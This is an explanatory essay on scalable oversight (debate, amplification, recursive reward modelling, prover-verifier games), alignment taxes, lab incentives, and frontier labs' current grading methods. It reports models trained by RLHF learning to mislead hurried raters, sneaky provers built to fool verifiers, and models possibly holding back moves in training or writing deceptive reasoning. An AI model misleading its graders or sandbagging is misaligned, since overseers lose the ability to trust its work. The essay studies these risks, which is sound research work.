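# Will frontier labs adopt scalable oversight? Cost and competitiveness as obstacles

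## What are scalable oversight schemes, and what would make one competitive?

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to give AI systems correct training feedback on work that human judges could not reliably assess unaided. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind put forward three of its best-known proposals (debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling) in 2018. Prover-verifier games followed in 2021. Each is a method for training a model, and each requires something that ordinary training does not. People in the field disagree about whether the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, will ever take on these extra requirements.

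### Ordinary feedback and where it fails

The ordinary method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model produces answers, people rate or compare them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rated answers become more likely. Training produces far more answers than people could read, so labs usually train a second model, the reward model, on the human ratings and use it to score the rest. For some tasks a program can do the scoring, as test suites often do for code. Researchers call any model or program that scores answers a grader. This approach assumes that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*.

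Suppose a company asks a coding model to rewrite the login system of a web service, and the model returns 15,000 changed lines with a tidy summary. The tests pass, but one line leaves old sessions open after a user resets a password, so an attacker who has already broken into an account keeps access. A reviewer with an hour reads the summary, samples a few files and approves the change. The model is rewarded for the approval, and the training update strengthens whatever made the change look good.

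Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with a standard RLHF pipeline and gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long stories and 18.3% on programming problems. Raters with a whole day per answer would presumably have caught more, but even a diligent engineer with 15,000 lines to review is in roughly the same position as the people in the study.

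*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how a person can supervise them. A person can demonstrate some tasks. RLHF suits tasks that a person can't perform but can judge on sight, such as a robot's backflip. In harder tasks, the answer may have a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice unless someone points it out, and that objection may also be flawed.

### Four ways to supply the score

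In debate, two AI systems, typically copies of one model, argue against each other before a judge, whose verdict rewards one at the other's expense. Each states an answer, and then they take turns making short statements. On the login change, Alice claims that it is safe to merge. Bob objects that a password reset leaves old sessions open. Alice replies that a clean-up function closes them. Bob then quotes the four lines that show the mobile app never calls it, so the judge now has to understand only those lines. Irving and colleagues base the scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical matter. If the claim holds, the best policy is to open with the honest answer, so after training the lab can use that opening answer without running the debate.

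Amplification uses a division of labour instead of an argument. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person answers a hard question with help from several copies of the current model. The person asks subquestions (which functions open a session? what happens to it on a reset?), the copies answer, and the person combines the answers into a verdict on the change. The model then learns to produce that verdict in a single step. The next round starts from a slightly better model, which can answer slightly harder subquestions. The method depends on whether the question can be split into pieces small enough to check. The experiments did not settle whether hard questions can be split this way, because they used five toy algorithmic tasks and a hand-written program in place of the person.

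Recursive reward modelling keeps the reward model of RLHF but gives the person AI assistants to help with scoring. Leike and colleagues propose training a first agent on tasks that people can score alone, using it to help people score a second agent on a harder task, and repeating the process with still harder tasks. For the login change, one assistant might summarise what each file now does while another lists the paths that no test covers. The engineer uses both reports to score the whole change, and the reward model learns from the score. Leike and colleagues class the method as a form of amplification that learns from reward instead of by imitation. They point out that the assistants have to cover every aspect of the work, because the new agent might arbitrarily change any aspect they miss. They leave open whether an early assistant's mistakes grow or shrink as the process repeats.

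A prover-verifier game trains a model to produce work that a weaker model can check. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil et al., 2021) introduced the idea, and *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) described a version built for language models at OpenAI. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A larger model, the prover, is randomly assigned a helpful or sneaky role. It is rewarded most for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong ones in the sneaky role. For the login change, the helpful prover would write code that the small model could follow, and the sneaky prover would try to write code whose session bug the small model would miss. This training requires someone to know already which solutions are correct. Kirchner and colleagues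 used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, but there is no known answer for a code change that nobody can assess.

What any such scheme has to deliver is a gap in reward between true answers and false ones. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure it as

log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and p(false) the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an agent has argued for that one instead. A judge who believes honest agents with probability 0.8 and liars with probability 0.6 yields a gap of about 0.29. In a small trial on 100 grade-school maths questions, debate produced the widest gap of the methods they tried. Their stand-in for RLHF, in which the judge hears a single case for one side, did no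 better than a judge who heard nobody. The agents lied because a prompt told them to. So the trial bears on what a liar would earn, and leaves open whether training on that reward would make a model honest.

### The alignment tax

A scheme can get the incentives right and still be impractical if its alignment tax is too high. The alignment tax is the money, time or capability a developer gives up by using an alignment method instead of the best alternative without it. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry describes the two extremes. With no tax, there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, and with the maximum tax, aligning the system means losing all of its performance.

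RLHF itself once carried a mild alignment tax. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that RLHF made the models worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining objective into the RLHF updates.

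Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separates the costs by where they fall:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned baseline. Leike would price it in extra computing at the time of use. If a developer must draw two answers and keep the better one to get back to the old level, the tax is 100%. (Drawing four answers on a tenth of tasks would add 30% by the same count, though the post gives 40%.)
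- A development tax is the effort and money that go into the alignment work: researchers, human raters, computing. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, most of it independent of the model's size.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between a pretrained model and a sufficiently aligned one. It was about nine months for GPT-3, and by 2022 about three. Leike expected trouble ahead here, because models that do work people struggle to evaluate would need AI-assisted evaluation, and the infrastructure for that did not yet exist.

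A performance tax applies to every query, whereas a lab pays a development tax before release and can spread it over all its customers. Most of the cost of debate and amplification is a development tax, because the finished model answers without a debate or a tree of subquestions.

The tax can also be negative. Human raters on average preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because the raw model was so hard to steer. How much tax a lab can bear depends on the job. Leike gives the example of a lab that uses AI to do the alignment research for its next model. If that research would cost 1% of the model's development without the tax, a tax of 1,000% raises it to 11%, which a lab might well accept. A commercial product with a tax of only 10% could lose many of its customers.

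### Two tests of competitiveness

Leike's categories measure the size of a tax, while Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asks whether a developer could accept it. He splits the question in two. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. Development and deployment taxes affect the first, and performance taxes affect the second. The size of the lead matters because a three-month delay would erase a one-month lead but not a six-month one. Other writers divide the question slightly differently. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses "implementation competitiveness" for roughly the first test, and AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* treats date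 and cost separately.

Debate could pass the performance test but fail the training test. Suppose a code-review model trained with debate reliably finds bugs like the one in the login change, and customers pay no more per query. But training it required 50,000 verdicts, each of which took a senior engineer forty minutes. That is about 33,000 hours, or some seventeen engineers working for a year (all of these numbers are illustrative). A rival that rewards its model whenever the test suite passes avoids this expense and releases first, even though its model misses the session bug.

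A prover-verifier game could have the opposite problem. The small verifier needs no engineers, so the lab keeps pace in training. But the model might learn to write login code only in short, plain steps and avoid a faster design that the verifier cannot follow. Customers who want the speed would go to the rival. In their mathematics experiments, Kirchner and colleagues found a loss of accuracy of this general kind, which they call a legibility tax.

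Hubinger judges the schemes on similar points. He notes that self-play, which debate relies on, had worked well in Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft, but that a human in the loop reduces the amount of training data. He worries that amplification may perform less well where a problem needs a flash of insight, which a tree of people answering subquestions may not reproduce. He credits recursive reward modelling with asking people only to score work, never to demonstrate it. He presents all of these as arguments from the structure of the schemes. Irving and colleagues had also suggested that playing the debate game may take more model capacity than knowing the answer does. In that case, models trained by debate would be weaker, and labs would be less inclined to use it. Their main counterargument was that looking for objections to one's own position is a good way to think, so strong models might learn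 to do it anyway.

### Full protocols and components

A lab could reduce the seventeen engineers' work by training a model to predict their verdicts. Irving and colleagues proposed this, and it is still debate as they meant it if the predictions match what the engineers would have decided. Other ways of reducing the work remove something the scheme depends on. A full protocol is an oversight scheme run as proposed, including the rules that its argument for soundness depends on. A component is one part of the scheme used without the rest, such as a model that writes critiques.

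Complexity theory shows what debate loses without an opponent trained to win. Let H(q, x) mean that the judge H accepts answer x to question q. Judging a single answer settles questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), which means that the judge will accept some answer. Adding one round of reply gives ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that the judge will accept some answer whatever objection y the opponent raises. Longer debates add further alternations of ∃ and ∀. With perfect play, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes finding perfect play in many board games. Judging single answers reaches only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Debate gets this extra reach from an opponent that looks for any objection that would defeat the answer, because training rewards it for winning. A critique model without that training finds some objections,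 but an answer that survives them can still be wrong.

Having an opposing debater is not enough to show that a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need to show before debate training could support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The models must not hold back strong moves during training to stop training from reinforcing those moves. A debater must not be able to win with an argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find. Human verdicts must be reliable enough on the questions at hand. Training must continue after deployment, and the system must be used where a few mistakes do little damage. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind.

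The requirement on the verdicts may be stricter than it sounds. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theory focused on the debate game and largely ignored learning. They describe problems where a learner with a perfect judge can make at most d mistakes, but where k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k.

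Components of these schemes don't have to meet most of these demands because they are meant to achieve less. If a lab has one model list suspected bugs for the engineer who rates the login change, the engineer may well catch the open sessions, which improves the reward. A lab can also run the same critic on finished code before merging it, to catch bugs without affecting training. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also distinguish oversight as a training method from oversight as a check on a model in use. So a lab could use critique models in all of its production training, the training of models that it releases or relies on, without adopting any of the full protocols. A critic adds a model call and some reading time to each rating, while full debate needs two players trained against each other, a judge for their arguments, and evidence that Buhl and colleagues' conditions hold.

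## Why do sceptics expect labs never to adopt them?

Sceptics of scalable oversight think that no frontier lab will take on the demands of a full protocol. Their argument has four premises:

1. Labs are racing each other, so each of them uses the cheapest training method that gives a good enough model.
2. Full protocols cost more than simple graders such as test suites and reward models.
3. The protocols pay off only when models do work that human judges can't assess, and by then it is too late to start building them.
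4. Nobody outside the labs makes them pay the extra cost.

If all four premises are true, labs will not adopt full protocols, though they might still use components. Different people defend different premises, and some of the strongest statements come from a researcher who helped invent debate and amplification and wants alignment methods that labs can use.

The claim that labs can't adopt scalable oversight schemes has three versions. In the economic version, the schemes are too expensive. In the organisational version, a lab could afford them, but its safety researchers lack the computing power to develop them and have no say in the main training run. In the technical version, the schemes are too complicated for a production pipeline, whatever the budget. Each version leads to a different prediction. If price is the obstacle, labs should adopt the schemes as costs fall. If authority is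 the obstacle, cheaper computing will change little until someone who cares about oversight controls the training run. If engineering is the obstacle, labs should adopt the simple parts and leave out anything that requires training several models together.

### Racing and the cheapest method

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate and amplification papers, has said that competitive pressure to develop AI is in some sense the only reason there is a problem. He gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design anyway, or they can refuse and give up a large range of things their AI could do, while a rival that approves such designs gets the benefits.

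In 2017 Christiano turned this worry into a demand on alignment research. An alignment method should produce systems as efficient and capable as the best that anyone could build by other means. It shouldn't need much more data or computation, extra engineering for each new domain, or limits on which techniques a developer may use. He would count a method as a success if its extra cost grows more slowly than the total. If a developer spends C in all and A(C) of that on alignment, then

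A(C) / C → 0 as the systems become more powerful.

If the 33,000 hours of engineers' verdicts in the earlier debate example cost $150 an hour, the total is about $5 million, which is 10% of a $50 million training run but only 0.5% of a $1 billion run. A critic that reads every rollout might add 20% to the computing bill of either run. All of these figures are illustrative. A fixed amount of human work could therefore meet Christiano's demand, provided that larger models don't need more of it, but a constant percentage overhead on every rollout could not.

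He gave two reasons for being so strict. First, it is easy to see when a method is plausibly competitive, but very hard to predict how far an uncompetitive one will fall short. Second, no developer can use an uncompetitive method unilaterally, because whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will by default build the most efficient systems.

Christiano expected society to accept some loss of efficiency for alignment, and he did not conclude that labs will reject every method that falls short. He thought coordination would get harder as the loss grew. In a later discussion, he predicted that alignment would take 5–50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while the researcher he was talking to expected 1–5%. Even the lower range would allow for some methods that cost more than the alternatives.

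The race is easy to document. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that about 100 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1. That number had grown sixfold by 2025, but most resources still went into making AI faster, smarter and cheaper. These figures show what labs care about most, but not that a lab always chooses the cheapest grader. A lab in a hurry may well pay more for a grader that gives it a better model. The sceptics' premise would be false if a leading lab trained its main model with an oversight method that it knew was more expensive than an alternative that scored equally well on its capability tests.

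### Hubinger's verdicts on cost

Hubinger's 2020 overview covers the economic and technical objections, although he never argues that labs will refuse the schemes. His main doubt about debate is that a human judge provides too little training data, so the model would have to learn much more from each verdict. He accepts that a model trained to predict the judge might solve this problem, but warns that it could create new ones for both safety and competitiveness.

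Hubinger had fewer doubts about how capable the finished model would be. If each debater can cross-examine earlier versions of the other, debate can in theory settle any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Recursive reward modelling reaches only NP by the same kind of analysis, so in theory debate should be able to produce the stronger system. But the proof assumes arbitrarily strong debaters, and Hubinger thought the difference might be very small for real ones.

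He thought amplification's competitiveness depended on what people want advanced AI for. He expected a model that imitates a person with AI help to be competitive at highly cognitive work, such as general-purpose decision-making, but not at tasks that need fine motor control. The cognitive work also has to be the kind that people can split up.

He also considered a variant in which the model learns from the approval of an AI-assisted person instead of imitating them. This might train the model more efficiently, because judging work is usually easier than producing it. But the model could learn to offer ideas that sound convincing but are worthless. If their faults take a long time to appear, the method will look more competitive at first than it is.

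The safety checks that Hubinger added to the schemes give some support to the technical version of the sceptics' argument. In his amplification proposals, a person helped by the model also has to look for deception or other catastrophic behaviour in the model under training. If models rarely pass this check, the lab has nothing to release. Training the model to pass makes passing more likely, but it may take far more oversight, and the model may learn to pass without being safe. Another proposal trains a reinforcement-learning agent and an amplification model side by side. Hubinger thought that training both could make the proposal significantly less competitive, though he noted that training one model to predict another is generally feasible.

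These verdicts are six years old and conditional, and Hubinger took no measurements. A lab could test whether full protocols cost more by training two copies of the same model, one with debate and the other with a simple grader, on the same total budget for computing and people's time. If the debate-trained copy did at least as well on tasks with known answers, the premise that full protocols cost more would be false for those tasks. It might still be true for tasks where arguments run longer or judges need more expertise.

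### A benefit that comes late

Labs need a reason to adopt even a cheap protocol, and Hubinger himself has said that the main reason hasn't arrived. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted in November 2025 from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, defines the hard part of oversight as supervising systems smarter than the supervisor. He judged that people could still understand what the models of that time were doing by reading their transcripts. AI help was useful because some transcripts were long and complex, but nothing in them was fundamentally beyond a human reader. Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, made a similar point in January 2026, saying, according to Transformer, that alignment researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet.

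Hubinger also worries about leaving the work until the end. One common plan is to build AI systems that do alignment research and let them solve the hard problems. He supports the plan but points out that those systems may need more time than labs in a race have. A sceptic can add that a lab with no working debate pipeline won't build one in the last few months before a release.

The premise conflates two points at which human judges fail. One comes when no person could assess the work even with unlimited time. The other comes much sooner, when a proper assessment takes longer than the lab is willing to pay for. The hurried raters in the study by Wen and colleagues had already reached the second point, and so has the engineer with an hour to review the login change. A scheme that helps her review the code more thoroughly in that hour is useful now, even if she can understand every line.

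Hubinger thinks that models are only now becoming capable enough for scalable oversight to start working, which could also explain why labs have started late. If so, labs couldn't have trained with these schemes much earlier, and the fact that they haven't is weak evidence about what they will do next. Two kinds of evidence would count against the sceptics' premise. A full protocol might produce a better model on work that experts can still check, which would show a benefit before models surpass their judges. Or a lab whose graders had failed might get a protocol working within a few months, which would show that labs can start late and still succeed.

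### The Superalignment pledge

A well-documented case supports the organisational version of the argument. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist. They started from the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve. OpenAI's earlier scalable alignment team had only about seven people, according to *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*. Superalignment had about 25 by the end.

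In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received close to 20%. The team got a much smaller share through the company's normal budget, which managers reviewed every quarter, and its requests for more between reviews were routinely refused. One source said that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

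Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the team's access to hardware got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problem had been there from the start. Palazzolo reports in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that Leike thought the team also had too little say over the company's work.

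All of these witnesses except Leike were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Later that summer it answered US senators who had asked in a letter (US Senate, 2024) whether it planned to honour the commitment. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to put 20% of its computing resources into safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). On 1 August Altman posted that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024). OpenAI also said in its letter that it had never meant the commitment for one team alone.

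OpenAI's 2023 wording partly supports it. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company said it expected "many teams to contribute", and it spread the computing over four years, so the period doesn't end until July 2027. But it also said the computing was for superintelligence alignment, and "safety efforts" is a much broader category that could include routine chatbot tests.

Nobody had told the team how to count the 20% either. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years with most of the total in the fourth. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If, hypothetically, the company's computing power had since grown tenfold, the full amount promised would be 2% of the new total.

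OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its broader research arm. *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, by Holmes, grants that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would put safety first. Still, a researcher who sits with the people training the main model may have more influence over it than one in a separate team. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they wanted tight feedback loops and rigorous testing, which Kahn read as a shift away from theoretical work on future systems. By August, nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

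The case is good evidence that safety researchers can lose an internal contest for computing power even when their company has publicly promised it to them. It is weaker evidence about adoption, because the pledge was for research, and none of these reports describes anyone asking to train a production model with debate or amplification and being refused. A direct test of the organisational explanation would need a lab where the people who develop oversight schemes also decide how the main model is trained. If that lab still used only simple graders, cost or engineering would be the better explanation.

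### Outside pressure and the sceptics' weak point

The senators' questions were a mild form of outside pressure, and the response restated the promise in looser terms. Christiano expected stronger forms of pressure to be difficult too. He thought regulation might require developers to invest enough in alignment, but he called enforcement within one country a huge headache. He thought enforcement between countries would be harder still, since a country that holds back its own AI industry risks falling behind a less careful one. The premise that nobody makes labs pay for oversight would be false if a law, a contract or an agreement between labs led one of them to train with a more expensive oversight method. Pauses like those OpenAI made in 2026 don't count, because a lab can resume training afterwards with the same graders.

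The best reply to the sceptics is that, even without outside pressure, labs already pay a good deal to make models reliable, as Leike's estimate for InstructGPT suggests, because customers won't use a model that ignores instructions or invents results. OpenAI and Anthropic also use language models to monitor other models' reasoning and to spot misuse, and Anthropic has built agents that audit new models, as Transformer describes. None of this is a full scalable oversight protocol, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that labs always choose the cheapest option. If simple graders visibly stopped working on valuable tasks, a lab would have a commercial reason to try something more expensive.

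Alignment research may be one of the first places where this happens. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents built to do this research must learn fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. A test suite can't score a judgement about whether a safety argument is sound. The paper names scalable oversight as one of two leading candidates for training these agents, and says it faces new difficulties there. The other candidate is generalisation, training a model on work people can check and relying on its good behaviour to carry over to work they can't. A lab in a hurry might well prefer generalisation because the lab can keep its existing graders.

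The reply's weak point is that some failures aren't visible. Everyone notices when the tests fail to run, but when a model learns to write convincing summaries of faulty code, approval ratings go up and the lab sees what looks like progress. The lab would switch methods at that point only if someone were already comparing the graders' scores with slower, more careful assessments of the same work. Making that comparison costs far less than training with debate, and a lab that did it would at least know when its simple graders had stopped working.

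## Which oversight methods do frontier labs use in training?

Frontier labs already use AI models to grade other AI models in production training, and most say so. As of October 2026, none had publicly reported training a released model with debate, amplification or any other full scalable oversight protocol. The methods they describe use parts of those protocols, such as a model that critiques answers or one that scores them against written rules.

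The strength of the evidence varies by method. A lab may state in a paper or a system card (the document on training and safety that accompanies a new model) that it used a method to train a released model. Journalists may report it from sources inside the lab. Otherwise, outsiders have to infer it from the tools the lab sells or from what former employees believe.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's best-documented method is deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues described in December 2024. The company used it for its o-series reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The method aims to train a model to recall and apply OpenAI's safety policy without having the text in its prompt.

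Training has two stages. In the first, a model receives a user's request with the relevant part of the policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. A judge model that also has the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. It then trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers with the policy text removed, so the model has to learn the rules. In the second stage, which is reinforcement learning, the judge model scores new answers without seeing the reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning directly could teach the model to make it deceptive.

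The first stage looks a little like amplification. With the policy and time to think, the model gives a better answer than it would alone, then learns to give that answer unaided. But no one divides the question into easier subquestions or combines the results. The method also deals mostly with requests where a person who knew the policy could judge the answer. It could teach a model to refuse to write malware, but it wouldn't help anyone find the session bug in the login change.

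For GPT-5, OpenAI trained the reasoning models with reinforcement learning and moved from training refusals to training "safe-completions", in which the model gives as much help as it safely can. The company's paper on the method (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward as a product:

r = h × s,

where h is a score for helpfulness and s a score for safety, each between 0 and 1. As an illustration, a very useful but risky answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.2 earns 0.18, while a more limited but safe one with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6. Reward models supply both scores. This is a more careful target than a simple refusal, but the graders still look at each finished answer without hearing an argument against it.

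OpenAI has also sold access to this kind of training. In 2025 it let outside developers fine-tune its o4-mini model by reinforcement learning with graders they chose, including a language model prompted to return a score. OpenAI therefore had the tools to train with model graders, and it very likely uses something similar for its own models, though this last point is an inference.

In 2025, Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew reported on a more ambitious method in The Information's *Why 'Universal Verifiers' Are OpenAI's Secret Weapon*. According to later accounts, a language model checks and grades another model's answers, using various sources to research them. Some readers connected this with the model that had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three OpenAI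 researchers discussed using general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, without formal proof-checking tools. That fits the press reports, but it doesn't establish what the grader was.

The nearest published scheme to the universal verifier is OpenAI's own prover-verifier game, but the two may be only loosely similar. In the game, the verifier is much weaker than the prover, which pushes the prover to be clear (both were GPT-4 models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other*). A grader that can look things up has more information than the model it grades, so it doesn't create that pressure. The public accounts of the universal verifier also don't mention a sneaky prover. If they are accurate, it is closer to an unusually well-equipped model grader than to a prover-verifier game.

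### Anthropic

Anthropic has trained its Claude models with constitutional AI since their first release. Bai and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 to make a model harmless without collecting human ratings of harmful answers. People write a list of principles, and the model uses them to criticise, rewrite and compare its own answers.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. Earlier versions were mostly lists of principles. Anthropic said that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including conversations where the constitution is relevant, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. Such rankings are a direct form of AI feedback, so Anthropic has publicly stated that it uses AI feedback in production training.

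Character training is a variant that Anthropic added with Claude 3 in 2024. The model writes messages that users might send, produces several replies based on a list of traits such as curiosity, and ranks the replies by how well they fit those traits. Anthropic then trains a preference model (a reward model that learns from comparisons) on the rankings. No person rates the replies, though Anthropic said its researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

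Geoffrey Irving, who co-authored the debate proposal with Christiano and Amodei, told 80,000 Hours in August 2026 that character training can be part of a plan for oversight. As models get stronger, they do more of the supervising, so the lab needs the supervising model to be good. Labs can't have a perfect future model supervise the training of its predecessors, so they have to rely on a weaker model to guide a stronger one. He doesn't think anyone knows whether this works.

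Irving's doubts come partly from experience. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had mostly learned to answer factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. After the team also trained it on poetry, it still answered factual questions politely but would readily write racist poems. Today's models generalise better, but he still sees them make many such mistakes. A grader with the same problem might apply its principles well to chat replies but badly to, say, research plans.

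Irving also described Anthropic's approach as a kind of virtue ethics with a few hard rules, and OpenAI's as a much longer set of rules with more emphasis on deferring to people. He knew less about Google DeepMind's.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's published safety plan is quite different from its description of how it trained Gemini. The plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues, April 2025), calls scalable oversight "amplified oversight". The aim is feedback as close as possible to what a person would give if they had unlimited time and understood every reason the AI had for its output. Debate is one of the main methods the plan proposes for producing such feedback.

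The Gemini 2.5 technical report, published the same year, describes a simpler arrangement. In safety training, the reward combined scores from a reward model trained on human preferences and a "critic", a language model prompted to grade responses against written rubrics. Google also said it had put more computing into reinforcement learning, using rewards that a program can verify and "generative" rewards from models.

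Despite its name, the Gemini critic gives a score rather than debating, and nothing in its description suggests that it is rewarded for finding flaws. The plan is good evidence that DeepMind's safety researchers take debate seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone has trained a Gemini model with debate.

### Open-weight developers

Companies that publicly release their models' weights often publish more about training than their closed competitors. The 2025 report on Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, contains one of the most detailed accounts of self-critique.

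For tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check the result, K2 writes several responses to a prompt, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics cover general qualities such as clarity, some are meant to block known tricks for raising the score, and others are instructions that people wrote for particular kinds of task. Responses that win these comparisons earn more reward.

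Moonshot also kept training the critic while K2 practised on tasks with checkable answers. It used the results to update the critic's judgement, hoping the improvement would carry over to tasks without checkable answers. This is close to the first step of recursive reward modelling, except that K2's critic gives the score itself instead of helping a person to give it. If the critic's skill at checking mathematics doesn't carry over to judging an essay, no person in the process may notice.

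Moonshot admitted that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous. An opposing debater could point out the unjustified confidence, but K2's training doesn't include one.

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had used constitutional AI to train DeepSeek-V3 on tasks that were hard to verify, with the model's own votes as feedback. A month later, it reported in its R1 paper that it had trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, purely by reinforcement learning, scoring answers with fixed rules instead of learned reward models. The company had found that models could exploit learned reward models in large-scale training, and that retraining the reward models took extra resources and complicated the pipeline. Its reasons for avoiding even a single reward model are the same cost and engineering objections that sceptics raise against full oversight protocols.

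By December 2025, DeepSeek was using a model grader with a separate rubric for each prompt to score DeepSeek-V3.2 on general tasks, but it still used rules to score reasoning and agent tasks. DeepSeekMath-V2, a specialised model with its own proof checker, comes closer to a prover-verifier game.

DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the result, and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and deciding whether an intermediate step was correct. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safeguards for autonomous systems, reports that the evidence for process reward models comes mainly from mathematics and code, and that open-ended work often has no labels for individual steps. It describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and concludes that it is too early to rank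 such methods for production agents.

The 2025 Qwen3 report from Alibaba's Qwen team describes three kinds of reward for general tasks. Rules checked things like format. An older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared answers with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the rest. Having a reference answer makes grading much easier, but someone must already know the answer, as in OpenAI's prover-verifier experiments.

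### The inventory

The table compares each of these methods with the most similar proposed protocol. The matches are loose, since no lab presents its method as a reduced version of debate or amplification.

| Developer and method | Nearest protocol | Kept | Dropped | Use in production training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: deliberative alignment | Amplification | Learning to give unaided an answer first produced with help | Subquestions; the person who combines the answers | Stated for the o-series |
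| OpenAI: safe-completions | Recursive reward modelling | Learned reward models | AI assistants for a human scorer; repeated rounds | Stated for GPT-5 |
| OpenAI: general model graders | Recursive reward modelling | A model that evaluates answers | The human scorer | Inferred from the fine-tuning service |
| OpenAI: "universal verifier" | Prover-verifier game | A model that checks solutions | Apparently the weak verifier and the sneaky prover | Reported, after The Information |
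| Anthropic: constitutional AI | Debate | Critique; a judge that compares two answers | A trained opponent; recursion; the argument for honesty | Stated for Claude |
| Anthropic: character training | Recursive reward modelling | A reward model built with AI help | Human scoring of each reply; harder tasks in stages | Stated, from Claude 3 |
| Google DeepMind: critic with rubrics | Recursive reward modelling | AI evaluation alongside human preferences | The person who uses the evaluation to give a verdict | Stated for Gemini 2.5 |
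| Google DeepMind: amplified oversight | Debate | The whole protocol, on paper | Nothing yet | Plan only |
| Moonshot AI: self-critique with rubrics | Recursive reward modelling | A critic that learns from easier tasks | The person it would assist | Stated for Kimi K2 |
| DeepSeek: self-voting, later rubric graders | Recursive reward modelling | AI evaluation of hard-to-verify answers | The human scorer; repeated rounds | Stated for V3 and V3.2 |
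| Alibaba: grader with reference answers | Prover-verifier game | A model that checks answers | The sneaky prover; training the verifier against it | Stated for Qwen3 |

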